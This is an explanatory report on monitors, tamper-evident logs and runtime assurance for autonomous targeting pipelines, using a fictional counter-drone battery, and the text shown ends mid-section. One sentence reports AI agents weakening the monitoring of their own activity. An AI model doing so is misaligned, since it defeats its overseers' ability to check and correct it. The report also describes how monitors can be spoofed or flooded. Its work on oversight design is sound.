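# Failure Monitors and Tamper-Evident Logs for Autonomous Targeting Systems

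## Targeting pipelines, their failures and the modules that watch them

A targeting pipeline is the chain of steps from sensor data to a recommendation to attack, or to the attack itself. People or software detect an object, classify it, track it and rank it against other candidates. Software has done parts of this work for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that the United States developed against incoming missiles and aircraft, has been in service since the early 1980s. It searches, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement. Guns of this type have mostly faced missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. In the legal study *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places.

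Targeting pipelines are used in two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human action. A decision-support system only produces assessments and recommendations, and at least one person must act on its output before any force is used. In both, a wrong output can lead to a strike on the wrong object. Engineers can attach a module to the pipeline that detects when it is failing and records what happened. People disagree about how much that module should be able to do, and much of the disagreement depends on how pipelines work and how they fail.

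### The targeting cycle, and where machines do the work

Armed forces plan attacks through a targeting cycle. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers condensed the American and NATO versions into six steps. They then worked out which tests international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, imposes at each step.

The cycle begins with goal analysis, in which a commander works out what the objectives set at higher levels require. Humans still do this work, and no legal test applies yet.

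In the next step, target analysis, staff find and describe possible targets, verify that they are military objectives, and estimate the risk to civilians. In NATO practice, a described target goes on a candidate list until reviewers validate it. Finding targets means correlating large volumes of intelligence, which suits machine learning. The Pentagon's Project Maven applies computer vision to drone video and satellite images to detect, classify and track objects. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data, for example to confirm that a flagged phone number is at a particular address. Judging whether an intelligence source is credible has proved harder to automate, according to Sari.

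In capability analysis, the third step, planners choose a weapon and a way of delivering it. The most demanding legal tests apply at this step. The expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and planners must reduce it as far as is feasible. Software already helps to estimate collateral damage. In capability assignment, the next step, a weapon is assigned to each target and the order is passed down. NATO staff list the approved targets in order of priority, and AI tools reportedly help with the ranking.

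In the fifth step, execution, the commander on the spot runs a smaller version of the whole cycle, up to what Kwik and colleagues call the execution moment, after which nobody can take the force back. Until then, the law requires the attacker to cancel if it turns out that an assumption behind the attack no longer holds. An autonomous weapon does most of its work at this step, comparing what its sensors pick up with a target profile that people defined in advance. The last step is assessment, in which staff establish what the attack did, feed that back into the goals and record it for later review. The Phalanx does a small part of this when it checks whether it has destroyed its target.

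The full cycle suits targets that planners know about beforehand. For targets that appear without warning, armed forces use a compressed version called dynamic targeting, in which the checks are less formal and the information about the target is often less detailed.

Machines are therefore used in every stage from discovery to execution, but Sari finds no existing system that automates the whole process. American planners are preparing for more automation. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, a few weeks after opening an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon envisions in the new text "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical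 operational decisions.

### Inside the pipeline

Kwik and colleagues also sketched the software needed to automate the cycle. The design is hypothetical, and they don't claim that all of it could be built today, but it provides a useful list of components, with twelve modules in two groups.

In the cognitive part, one module lists the available decisions, each a combination of a target, a weapon and a method of delivery. Another predicts the possible results of each decision and their probabilities. An evaluation module scores those results on values such as military advantage and civilian life, and the researchers suggest training it on examples scored by human annotators. The remaining two modules weight the scores by the probabilities and extract details such as weapon type and timing.

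The reasoning part applies explicit rules to what comes out. Write MA for the expected military advantage of a decision and IH for the incidental harm to civilians. A decision passes the proportionality test if

IH / MA ≤ p,

where p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. A second filter keeps the decision with the lowest ratio of IH to MA. A third comes from Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions: where two targets offer about the same advantage, it picks the one with less expected harm. Two more modules throw out decisions that breach weapons treaties or fall short of the commander's goals. The last two combine the results and rank whatever survives by military advantage.

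An engineer or a lawyer can read the rules in the reasoning part and check them one at a time. The cognitive part may consist of neural networks, for which the researchers propose statistical checks, such as measuring each module's accuracy. A strike can therefore pass every legal test because of a wrong number. If the recognition software mistakes a bus full of civilians for a troop carrier, IH comes out low, MA comes out high, and the ratio falls well under p, even though each rule has worked as intended. Most of the errors a monitor needs to catch arise before the rules are applied.

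The law also sets no number for p, and Kwik and colleagues note that lawyers often describe these assessments as qualitative and subjective. A monitor has a much firmer basis for checking identification than for checking proportionality, because there is a right answer about whether the vehicle is a bus, but two reasonable commanders may disagree about whether a given harm is excessive. None of the twelve modules monitors the others. The original list also has no module that tests whether a target is military at all, although a later version of the framework adds one.

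### A fictional counter-drone battery

Suppose a gun battery protects an air base from small drones. Software merges readings from a radar and a camera into tracks, one for each object in the sky. A classifier labels every track as a hostile drone, a friendly drone, a civil aircraft, a bird or unknown. The software compares the label with a database of flight plans and friendly identification codes, ranks the hostile tracks by urgency and sends the most urgent one to a gun. Normally a crew member approves each shot. When many drones arrive at once, the crew can switch the battery to fire without approval, which makes it an autonomous weapon system that they supervise. The battery classifies 10,000 tracked objects a month.

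The system can fail by firing at something harmless or by letting an attacking drone reach the people on the base.

There is pressure to field real batteries of this general type quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 US order under which legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

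### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that are used interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a broken part, a mistake in the code or a gap in the training data. An error is a wrong value or state that the fault produces inside the system. A failure occurs when the system's output differs from what it should be. What programmers call a "software error" is usually a fault in this vocabulary. The table traces five causes through the battery.

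| Cause | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Ice builds up on the radar | The track shows far too low a speed | The battery labels an attacking drone a bird |
| Software error | A programmer confused feet with metres | The track shows the wrong altitude | A light aircraft gets the label "hostile drone" |
| Stale database entry | Nobody entered this month's friendly codes | The lookup finds no match for a friendly drone | The battery recommends shooting it down |
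| Unfamiliar scene | The training images included no kites | The classifier gives a kite a high score as a drone | The kite goes to the top of the list |
| Deliberate deception | The classifier relies heavily on the strength of the radar echo | A cheap decoy with a reflector registers as a large drone | The gun fires at the decoy while the real drone gets past |

A fault can lie dormant for months. The confusion of units, for example, does no harm until an aircraft flies at a height where it changes the label. An error can also disappear before it causes a failure, as when the object turns away and the battery drops the track. The designer of a monitor can have it read the pipeline's internal values, where it may catch an error before it becomes a failure, or only the final output, where it can detect only the failure itself.

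In the kite and decoy cases, the radar, the camera and the code all work as their builders intended, so a self-test that looks for broken parts will pass. The outdated code list is similar, since the database correctly returns the entry it holds. To catch these failures, a monitor needs another source of information about what is in the sky, or a way to recognise inputs the pipeline can't handle reliably.

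### Monitor, log and intervention

A monitor is a separate component that observes the pipeline while it runs and checks whether it is failing. A passive monitor can read from the pipeline and raise an alarm but cannot change what the pipeline does. Automatic intervention means the monitor changes the pipeline's output without waiting for a person, for example by blocking a shot, aborting an engagement or switching to a backup. An audit log records, in time order, the pipeline's inputs, outputs and actions, along with the actions of the monitor and the humans.

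The battery could have a log, a monitor or an intervention without the other two. With only a log, investigators could reconstruct a bad shot a week later, but nothing would have warned the crew at the time. Whether somebody could secretly alter the log is a separate problem. With only a monitor, a lamp would light up on the console, but nobody could prove afterwards that it had. With only an intervention, a fixed block would keep the gun from firing towards the runway whatever label the classifier produced. The block would not check whether the pipeline was failing, and it would leave no record.

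Products tend to combine automatic intervention with calls for human help. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026) surveys software for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed ones. It lists runtime assurance monitors and auditable data from simulations and flights as separate design choices. In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted component takes over from a complex, untrusted one when the system is about to cross a safety limit. In these aircraft, it can switch the software to a fallback mode or hand control back to the operator. Mako gives no figures for how often such monitors catch a real failure.

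The same survey reports that in April 2026 a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy software during a single three-hour flight. This is a practical reason to keep the monitor separate from the pipeline, since a monitor built into one company's software would stop working when the aircraft switched to another's.

### What the US directive requires

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires enough testing to give confidence that the weapons are "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The weapons must also complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The directive does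 not rank these two options.

Its glossary defines failure more broadly than the engineers do. It includes a "perceived" loss of function as well as an actual one, and lists causes ranging from coding errors and human error to jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. It also treats minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, so a weapon that avoids all risk "by never engaging targets" does not meet the standard.

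The directive covers monitors in less detail. Before an autonomous weapon reaches the field, three senior officials must verify that a "monitoring regime" exists to detect changes in the environment, the data inputs and how people use the weapon. A team that reviews data every quarter could meet this requirement, without any component that judges each output as it appears. The fictional battery would probably not need even this check, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as drones. The armed services would still have to watch for changes that call for new tests. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but it does not require a log or assign anyone to keep one.

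It also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which may exclude software that only advises. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

The 2023 text may be replaced. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that month, expressing concern about a rapid rewrite and asking what would offset the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 version was still the latest known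 public text, though the Pentagon may have revised it without publishing the result, given how it handled its targeting doctrine in April.

A nonbinding Pentagon memo from 2021 encourages real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed the officials in charge of 10 military AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of those projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so the survey cannot show how common this gap is.

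### Four views of the module

Some people think the monitoring module should only watch and record, because a component that can interfere with the pipeline can also do damage. Others want it to stop the system automatically, since a bad shot may be over before anyone has read the alarm. A middle position is that it should warn a person, who then decides what to do. Some would not rely on it at all, because they expect it to miss the most important failures or think its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

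## The case for a module that watches and records but does not act

A monitor that can stop a weapon can also stop it at the wrong moment. Suppose the gun battery at the air base has a monitor that can hold fire, and a loose connector makes it report a failure while ten drones are on their way in. The guns stop firing, and people on the base die because of a part added for safety. If the monitor could only record, the same loose connector would put a false entry in the log but would not stop the guns.

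A similar problem, with milder results, occurred on the International Space Station. The safety system of Robonaut2, a robot that works alongside astronauts, reacted to possibly inaccurate readings by freezing a joint until a controller on the ground found the cause. *Embedding runtime verification post-deployment for real-time health management of safety-critical systems* notes that, while it waited, the robot was an obstacle instead of an asset. The paper describes a monitor that engineers later fitted to diagnose such faults.

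Supporters of passive monitors claim other advantages as well. Engineers can add one to a weapon that has already passed its safety reviews without repeating those reviews. An enemy who learns how to trigger the monitor gains nothing, because it cannot stop the weapon. Investigators can also read its log as evidence about the pipeline alone, because the monitor did not affect the events it recorded. These advantages depend on the monitor having no influence on the pipeline, which leaving out the stop function does not guarantee.

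### How a monitor can interfere by accident

*COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a working-group report from a European research network, names two sources of interference. One is instrumentation, the code or probes that get data out of the observed system. The other is deployment, meaning where and how the monitor runs.

The easiest way to get data out of the pipeline is to add lines to its program that report its variables, but each line takes time to run, and the pipeline could miss its deadlines. Schumann and Moosbrugger, in *Unobtrusive Software and System Health Management with R2U2*, relay a second-hand story about small student drones that crashed in flight after the students added print statements to log a few more variables. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) explains that software probes cause delays, which can upset the timing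 of programs that run side by side. Hardware that passively reads the data on the system's internal connections avoids these delays.

A deployed monitor can cause trouble when it and the pipeline share something that one of them can use up or break, so engineers separate the two wherever they can, starting with the data link. A one-way optical link has only a light source on the pipeline's side and only a detector on the monitor's side, so no fault in the monitor's software can send anything back. An ordinary network connection is inadequate even if nobody plans to send commands over it, because the receiver normally confirms each message and the sender may wait for the confirmation. On a one-way link, the pipeline sends each message without waiting for a reply. The monitor can't request a lost message again, so the pipeline has to number its messages to make any gap visible in the log.

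The monitor also has its own processor and memory, so it cannot take computing time from the pipeline or overwrite the pipeline's data. An isolated power supply keeps a short circuit in the monitor from lowering the pipeline's voltage.

A separate clock means that the pipeline never has to wait for the monitor, but the monitor may skip a value or read one twice. *Copilot* (Pike, Goodloe and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a monitor that checks whether a variable keeps repeating the pattern 0, 1, 1. If the program correctly produces 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and the monitor skips a value, it may see 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and raise a false alarm. If the program wrongly produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and the monitor reads one value twice, it may see the correct pattern and miss the failure. Pike and colleagues avoid most of these errors by giving the program and monitor a common clock and a fixed timetable, and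 they accept that a monitor on a separate processor needs extra synchronisation. In a targeting pipeline, numbered messages stamped with the pipeline's own time would provide much of this synchronisation.

Engineers can then try to prove that whatever contact remains is harmless. They have to show that, for every input, the pipeline gives the same output with the monitor attached as without it, and still meets its deadline. When the two take turns on one processor, the deadline part comes down to a sum. Write P for the longest time the pipeline can need in one cycle, M for the longest time the monitor can need, and D for the time available. The monitor cannot make the pipeline late if

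P + M ≤ D.

A 10-millisecond cycle has at least 2 milliseconds to spare if the pipeline never needs more than 7 and the monitor never needs more than 1. The proof depends on both worst-case figures being right, and hardware can make them wrong. Pike and colleagues mention the cache, a small fast memory that makes running times hard to predict. If the monitor runs on a separate processor, its worst-case time, M, drops out of the sum, and monitoring adds only the time the pipeline needs to put its data on the tap.

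Separation also protects the monitor from the pipeline. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity, which is a reason to keep a monitor where the software it watches cannot reach it. The pipeline could still send the monitor false data or no data.

### Copilot and R2U2

Two NASA-funded research tools show how much progress engineers have made on this. The evidence comes from aircraft and small computers because neither tool was built for weapons.

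Copilot is a language for writing monitors. An engineer states a condition, such as engine temperature rising more than 2.3 degrees in 0.2 seconds, and Copilot generates a small program that samples the relevant variables at scheduled times and calls a function when the condition holds. Pike and colleagues set four rules for these monitors. A monitor must not change what the observed program does unless the monitor has detected a failure. It must not alter the program's schedule, it should make re-approval of the program as easy as possible, and it should add little size, weight or power use.

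The exception in the first rule means that a Copilot monitor is not necessarily passive, because the engineer decides what the function does when Copilot calls it. The monitor is passive if the function writes to a log, but the same monitor, checking the same condition, intervenes automatically if the function shuts off the engine. A buyer who wants a passive monitor has to check the wiring and that function rather than rely on the product's name.

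Copilot's developers control overhead mainly by limiting it in advance. The generated program uses a fixed amount of memory and contains no loops, so M has an upper limit. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) added a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the generated program behaves exactly as the engineer's specification requires. While testing the tool, they found several bugs in Copilot, including one in which the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0.

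NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors that went through this proof. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. Even in this careful case, engineers proved that the monitors compute the right result but relied on randomised tests and memory measurements to check the limits on time and memory. The proof also assumes that the user-written function Copilot calls does not alter the monitor's memory.

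The monitor R2U2, whose name originally stood for Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit, must be unobtrusive by design. It reads a stream of data and outputs a stream of verdicts on whether a given rule holds. An earlier version on a dedicated chip detected a failing altimeter on a NASA drone. Schumann and Moosbrugger moved R2U2 to a 16-core co-processor and left the observed software on the main processor of the same credit-card-sized board. The software kept its variables in shared memory, and the monitor copied them from there.

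Writing one variable took about 7.5 nanoseconds, roughly the same as writing to ordinary memory, and the time did not change measurably while the monitor was reading. The whole monitoring setup used about 1.5 watts, though Schumann and Moosbrugger advise caution with this number because they could not measure the board's components separately. One update of the monitor's main process took about 13 microseconds, or 28 with data transfer. The monitor slowed down when the observed software wrote at a high rate. This is safer than the monitor slowing the software, although a monitor that falls behind may miss something.

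The prototype does not achieve full separation. A helper program on the main processor moved the data and could also start corrective actions. Only the monitor's own software kept it from writing to the shared memory, whereas a one-way link would have made writing impossible.

*Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) reports a similar result for a simulated inspection rover. External monitors that enforced nothing added almost no overhead, and that overhead stayed nearly constant as missions grew longer. All these monitors handled fairly small amounts of data. A targeting pipeline produces radar returns and video, and copying those to a monitor is a much bigger job than copying an altitude and a speed. These results are good evidence that a monitor reading labels, tracks and scores would add little overhead, but weaker evidence for one that needs every image.

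### What a passive monitor does to certification

The claim about recertification also rests mostly on aviation. Schumann and Moosbrugger explain that nobody may modify flight software once it has passed certification, and that adding a monitor to the code would mean certifying all of it again, which is out of the question in most projects. Their co-processor leaves the code unchanged. Pike and colleagues' approach also leaves the source code unchanged, but they are more cautious and claim only that it may make recertification less onerous.

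Copilot's later history shows why this caution was right. In *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* (2024), the developers Goodloe, Scott and Perez recall that their early monitors flew as research, and that they never told safety officials the monitors reduced any known hazard. Then NASA engineers asked whether Copilot could help protect drone flights against unsafe mode changes and coming too close to other aircraft. Monitors for that purpose would count as critical flight software, which safety officials would have to review and approve. The developers also warn that a mistake in adding a monitor can cause the whole mission to fail, and they built a second tool, Ogma, to generate the connecting code automatically.

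Even a monitor that cannot stop anything can need a full review, because people rely on it. If the battery's crew fires more readily when the monitor raises no alarm, a missed failure can contribute to a bad shot even though the monitor is not connected to the gun.

Under the September 2026 order, an American counter-drone weapon needs a second review if adding the module counts as a material change that creates a new risk. A module that can stop the gun from firing probably counts, since it adds a new way for the gun to fail when the base needs it. A passive monitor connected through a one-way tap has a fair chance of not counting, but the monitor and its connection still need their own review.

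### An alarm that is no use to the enemy

An attacker can exploit a stop function. If the battery held fire whenever its radar and camera disagreed, an attacker who discovered this could try to make them disagree, and the safety device would then keep the defenders from firing. With a passive monitor, the same trick produces a log entry, and the defenders learn which deception the enemy is trying. Engineers have already done related civilian work with R2U2, using it on a NASA drone to diagnose attacks such as GPS spoofing, the sending of false satellite navigation signals.

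A monitor that cannot act gives an enemy less reason to trigger it falsely, but this advantage shrinks if people respond to its alarms. An enemy who can set off a hundred false alarms may persuade the crew to ignore the next one, or to stop firing. Even if nobody watches the monitor, its storage is limited, and an enemy who triggers thousands of entries could fill it. The enemy gains nothing only if the monitor has enough storage and nobody sees its alarms during the fight.

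### The ethical black box

The best-known proposal for such a recorder comes from civilian robotics. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They argued that investigators need one to find out how and why a robot caused an accident and to establish responsibility, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots that lack this transparency.

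*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. Under the standard, data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, and the recorder must not affect what the robot does. The paper acknowledges that one of its own suggested uses breaks this rule. A robot that uses its recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?" has to read data back from it.

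The draft has fields for the robot's motor instructions and what the motors did, battery level, and readings from touch, infrared, motion and temperature sensors. It also has fields for sound clips, camera frames, typed or spoken commands, the robot's replies, and its decisions with the reasons for them. Motor and short-range sensor data are added to the record every 2 seconds by default, and camera frames every 10 seconds or less often. Typed or spoken commands are added when they occur. When the storage is full, new records replace the oldest.

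Nearly all of these fields are optional. Apart from housekeeping fields such as the checksum, each operational record needs only the time on the robot's clock, which may differ from the recorder's. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft without recording any decisions. The checksum will reveal accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can compute a new one, so a log that must resist tampering by a dishonest owner needs something stronger, such as a hash chain. Winfield described the draft as incomplete in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), since it covers only the data and their format. By then the project had built and tested model recorders for at least two small robots.

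The default intervals would be far too long for the gun battery. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres between two sensor records and 300 metres between two camera frames, and the classifier may change its label several times in that time. A recorder for a targeting pipeline would have to write an entry whenever a label, a ranking or an approval changed, and keep the sensor data that led to the change. The draft is more useful as a model for the one-way rule and for recording reasons next to decisions.

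Winfield and Jirotka argue for a recorder, but they do not argue against intervention. The draft's rules would allow a robot to carry both an ethical black box and an emergency stop. People who want a module that only watches and records can use Winfield and Jirotka's reasons for keeping a passive record, but they need other arguments for leaving out the emergency stop.

### Trials in which nobody acts on the alarms

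One reason to keep the monitor from acting is that nobody yet knows how good it is. In a monitor-only trial, engineers attach it to a working pipeline, where it checks every output. It logs each alarm and the action it would have taken, but nobody acts on the alarms. Afterwards, reviewers use other evidence, such as flight plans, wreckage and longer stretches of video, to establish which outputs were right. They should do this without seeing the alarms, which might sway them.

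Suppose the battery runs such a trial for a month. The reviewers find that the pipeline labelled 9,950 of its 10,000 tracks correctly and 50 wrongly. The monitor raised an alarm on 199 of the correct labels and 40 of the wrong ones, so its false alarm rate is 199/9,950, or 2%, and its detection rate is 40/50, or 80%. If the monitor had been able to overrule the pipeline, it would have done so 239 times, and the pipeline was right in 199 of those cases. Because the monitor only recorded its alarms, the commander learns this without it having blocked any justified shots.

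A trial of this kind measures false alarms much better than detection, because correct outputs are plentiful and failures are rare. If the monitor had raised no false alarms on the 9,950 correct labels, its true false-alarm rate would be below about 3/9,950, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. But if the month had contained only five failures and the monitor had caught them all, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, since a monitor with that rate would catch five in a row about one time in twenty. Engineers can gather more evidence by replaying recorded failures or flying test targets.

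Both calculations treat the tracks as independent, but they often aren't. Two hundred tracks from one flock of birds are closer to a single observation than to two hundred. Data from a quiet month are also a poor guide to how the monitor would perform in a mass attack, when the crew switches to automatic fire and a wrong stop would do the most harm. The trial has to include such conditions, or at least exercises that resemble them, before anyone uses its results to give the monitor control over the gun.

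A monitor that only records gives clean results because it does not affect what happens. If it could hold fire, some evidence would be lost, because an object that flew away without being shot at would leave no wreckage for reviewers to examine. Accident investigators would also have to ask whether the monitor helped to cause the accident. Even a visible warning lamp affects the measurement, because a crew member who sees it may look again and correct the label, so the trial measures the crew and the monitor together. The alarms therefore have to stay hidden from the crew to get the cleanest figures.

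### When the monitor is right and nobody stops the shot

The main objection to a monitor that only records, with its alarms hidden, is that it lets a foreseen harm happen. Schumann and Moosbrugger describe the loss of Schiaparelli, a European Mars lander. Its software mishandled readings from a motion sensor, computed a negative altitude and switched off the braking rockets about 3.7 kilometres up, as if the lander were already on the ground. A simple check that altitude cannot be negative would have caught the error at once, but a passive monitor with that check would only have logged it, and the lander would still have crashed. Similarly, if a targeting pipeline mistakes a bus full of civilians for a troop carrier, a monitor that detects the error but only logs it does not protect the passengers.

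Supporters of the passive design reply that "foreseen" is too strong. When an alarm goes off, nobody knows whether it is true, and in the invented trial five alarms out of six were false. If the battery had acted on all of them, some of the attacking drones might have reached the people it protects. Supporters add that only the module is passive. The battery can keep its fixed block on firing towards the runway, and the crew can still cease fire. Intervening well also takes more than stopping, as the loss of the Schiaparelli lander shows, because shutting things down destroyed it. Something would have had to keep the rockets burning and use the radar altimeter, which was reading correctly. Runtime assurance covers that kind of takeover, and it needs a backup that engineers trust more than the original.

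This is a good reply while nobody knows how reliable the alarms are, which a trial is supposed to establish. Suppose the trial shows that one type of alarm is almost always right, and that type of alarm then goes off before a strike on a building that will still be there in an hour. Letting the strike go ahead risks lives and protects nobody. The reply is much stronger for the air base under attack, where holding fire can also kill people.

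An attacker has a legal duty to cancel a mistaken strike, but an alarm inside a sealed recorder reaches nobody who could do so. Supporters can answer this objection by sending the alarms to the crew as well as to the log. The measurements would then be less clean, and an enemy would have some reason to trigger the alarms.

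## The case for a module that can stop the system

Alarms help only if the crew has time to act on them. When the battery fires without approval, it may shoot a fraction of a second after the classifier assigns a label. Nobody can read a warning, judge whether it is true and reach a switch that quickly.

A warning can't help an operator who is unable to respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice called out the altitude, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times, but the student was unconscious. During the third call, a system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A module that could only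 issue warnings would not have saved this pilot, though one rescue can't show how often such systems intervene wrongly.

Some weapons have no crew to warn. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, among the weapons that can already select and engage targets. Jamming can also cut a weapon's link to its operator. If a weapon cannot stay within its limits and cannot reach its operator, terminating the engagement is the only one of the US directive's two options left.

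Supporters of automatic stops also argue that a passive module affects the outcome. A designer who connects the alarm only to a recorder has decided in advance that the weapon will go through with attacks the monitor has flagged. That decision may be right if most alarms are false, but the designer still has to defend it. It is also hard to reverse. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field, which is a reason to decide whether to include a stop function before anyone buys the weapon.

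### Simplex, or how a simple controller guards a complex one

Stopping can be unsafe, as the loss of the Schiaparelli lander showed, so runtime assurance hands control to a trusted backup instead. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, whose principle Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

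Sha's example was sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they haven't proved correct and a slow one they have. The system runs the fast program and checks whether the result is complete and in order. If it isn't, the system discards the result and runs the slow program. The list always comes out right, and the engineers only have to prove that the check and the slow program work.

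A vehicle or a weapon can't throw away a bad result, because a bad command has physical effects. The check therefore has to look ahead, and it repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command. This controller may be a neural network or a human pilot.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from that state, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
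4. If not, the switch sends the backup's command instead.

If the backup can keep the system safe now, it will be able to do so at every later step, whatever the untrusted controller proposes. This is because the switch passes a command only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards, and the backup's own commands preserve that ability. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat this proof when they change the untrusted controller, which would be a great advantage for a pipeline whose developers keep retraining its models. The proof assumes that the monitor correctly measures the current state and predicts the next one.

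### Switching while the backup can still recover

A monitor that waits for a rule to be broken has usually waited too long. Hobbs and colleagues explain this with a car heading for a wall. Write d for the distance to the wall, v for the speed and a for the strongest braking the car can manage. The car has not hit the wall as long as d is above zero, but it can still stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2ad.

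At 100 miles an hour, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 125 metres to stop. If the monitor hands over to the brakes 50 metres from an obstacle, the car will crash even if the brakes work perfectly. The monitor has to switch at the edge of the region from which the backup can recover, with a margin for delays and measurement errors.

The air base might add a small guided missile to its guns. The missile flies at 200 metres per second, and its backup is to turn away and come down in an empty field, which takes 3 seconds, so it must begin the turn at least 600 metres before the target. A monitor that needs a tenth of a second to react adds 20 metres to that distance, and a crew member who needs 5 seconds to decide adds 1,000. If the target is 1,500 metres away at launch, the missile will reach the 600-metre point before the crew member has decided. A shell has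 no backup once it has left the barrel, so a monitor has to act before the gun fires. For any weapon, the recoverable region ends at what Kwik and colleagues called the execution moment.

A designer could make the module safer by having it switch early, but it would then interfere too often. In a 1995 study by the developers of Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would leave the jet just scraping the ground.

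The designers of Auto GCAS also ranked their requirements in an unexpected order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Auto GCAS must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. It must also disable itself when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Under that rule, the loose connector in the earlier example would disable the stop function instead of the guns, provided the module could recognise its own fault. However, the rule would also let an enemy disable the module by breaking its inputs.

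A simple switch may flip back and forth between the two controllers near the edge of the safe region, so some designs "latch", meaning the backup keeps control until a set condition holds, such as a person handing control back. Other designs replace the switch with a filter that selects the safe command u closest to the proposed command u* by minimizing the squared distance between them, ‖u − u*‖². Such a filter could keep the battery's barrel from swinging across the runway while interfering as little as possible with its aim. But the decision to fire has no nearest safe version, so a monitor can only allow, delay or block the shot.

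A more serious obstacle to using these methods in a targeting pipeline is that they can't determine what a target is. Auto GCAS uses a map of the ground to keep a jet from hitting it. A monitor can similarly use position, speed and time to compute whether a weapon is about to leave its permitted area, but not whether a vehicle is a bus full of civilians. Runtime assurance can therefore come close to proving that a weapon will respect limits on place, time and direction of fire, but its protection against a wrong identification can be no more reliable than the alarm that triggers it.

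### The aviation standard and its coverage rule

Aircraft engineers have turned the idea into a standard. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving during design that a complex function is safe. ASTM also intends it for off-the-shelf functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards.

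*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, described the draft of this edition while the committee was still voting on it. The draft has the same main parts as Simplex, plus an input manager, which checks incoming data before the other parts use it. The parts around the untrusted function must meet the assurance level that the function's job requires. If a neural network does a job in which an error could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the backup must satisfy the strictest requirements, even though the network doesn't.

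The draft also has a coverage rule. Engineers list the conditions in which the complex function is supposed to operate. For each one, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the whole system safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or forbid operation in those conditions. The rule might give the following results for the fictional battery.

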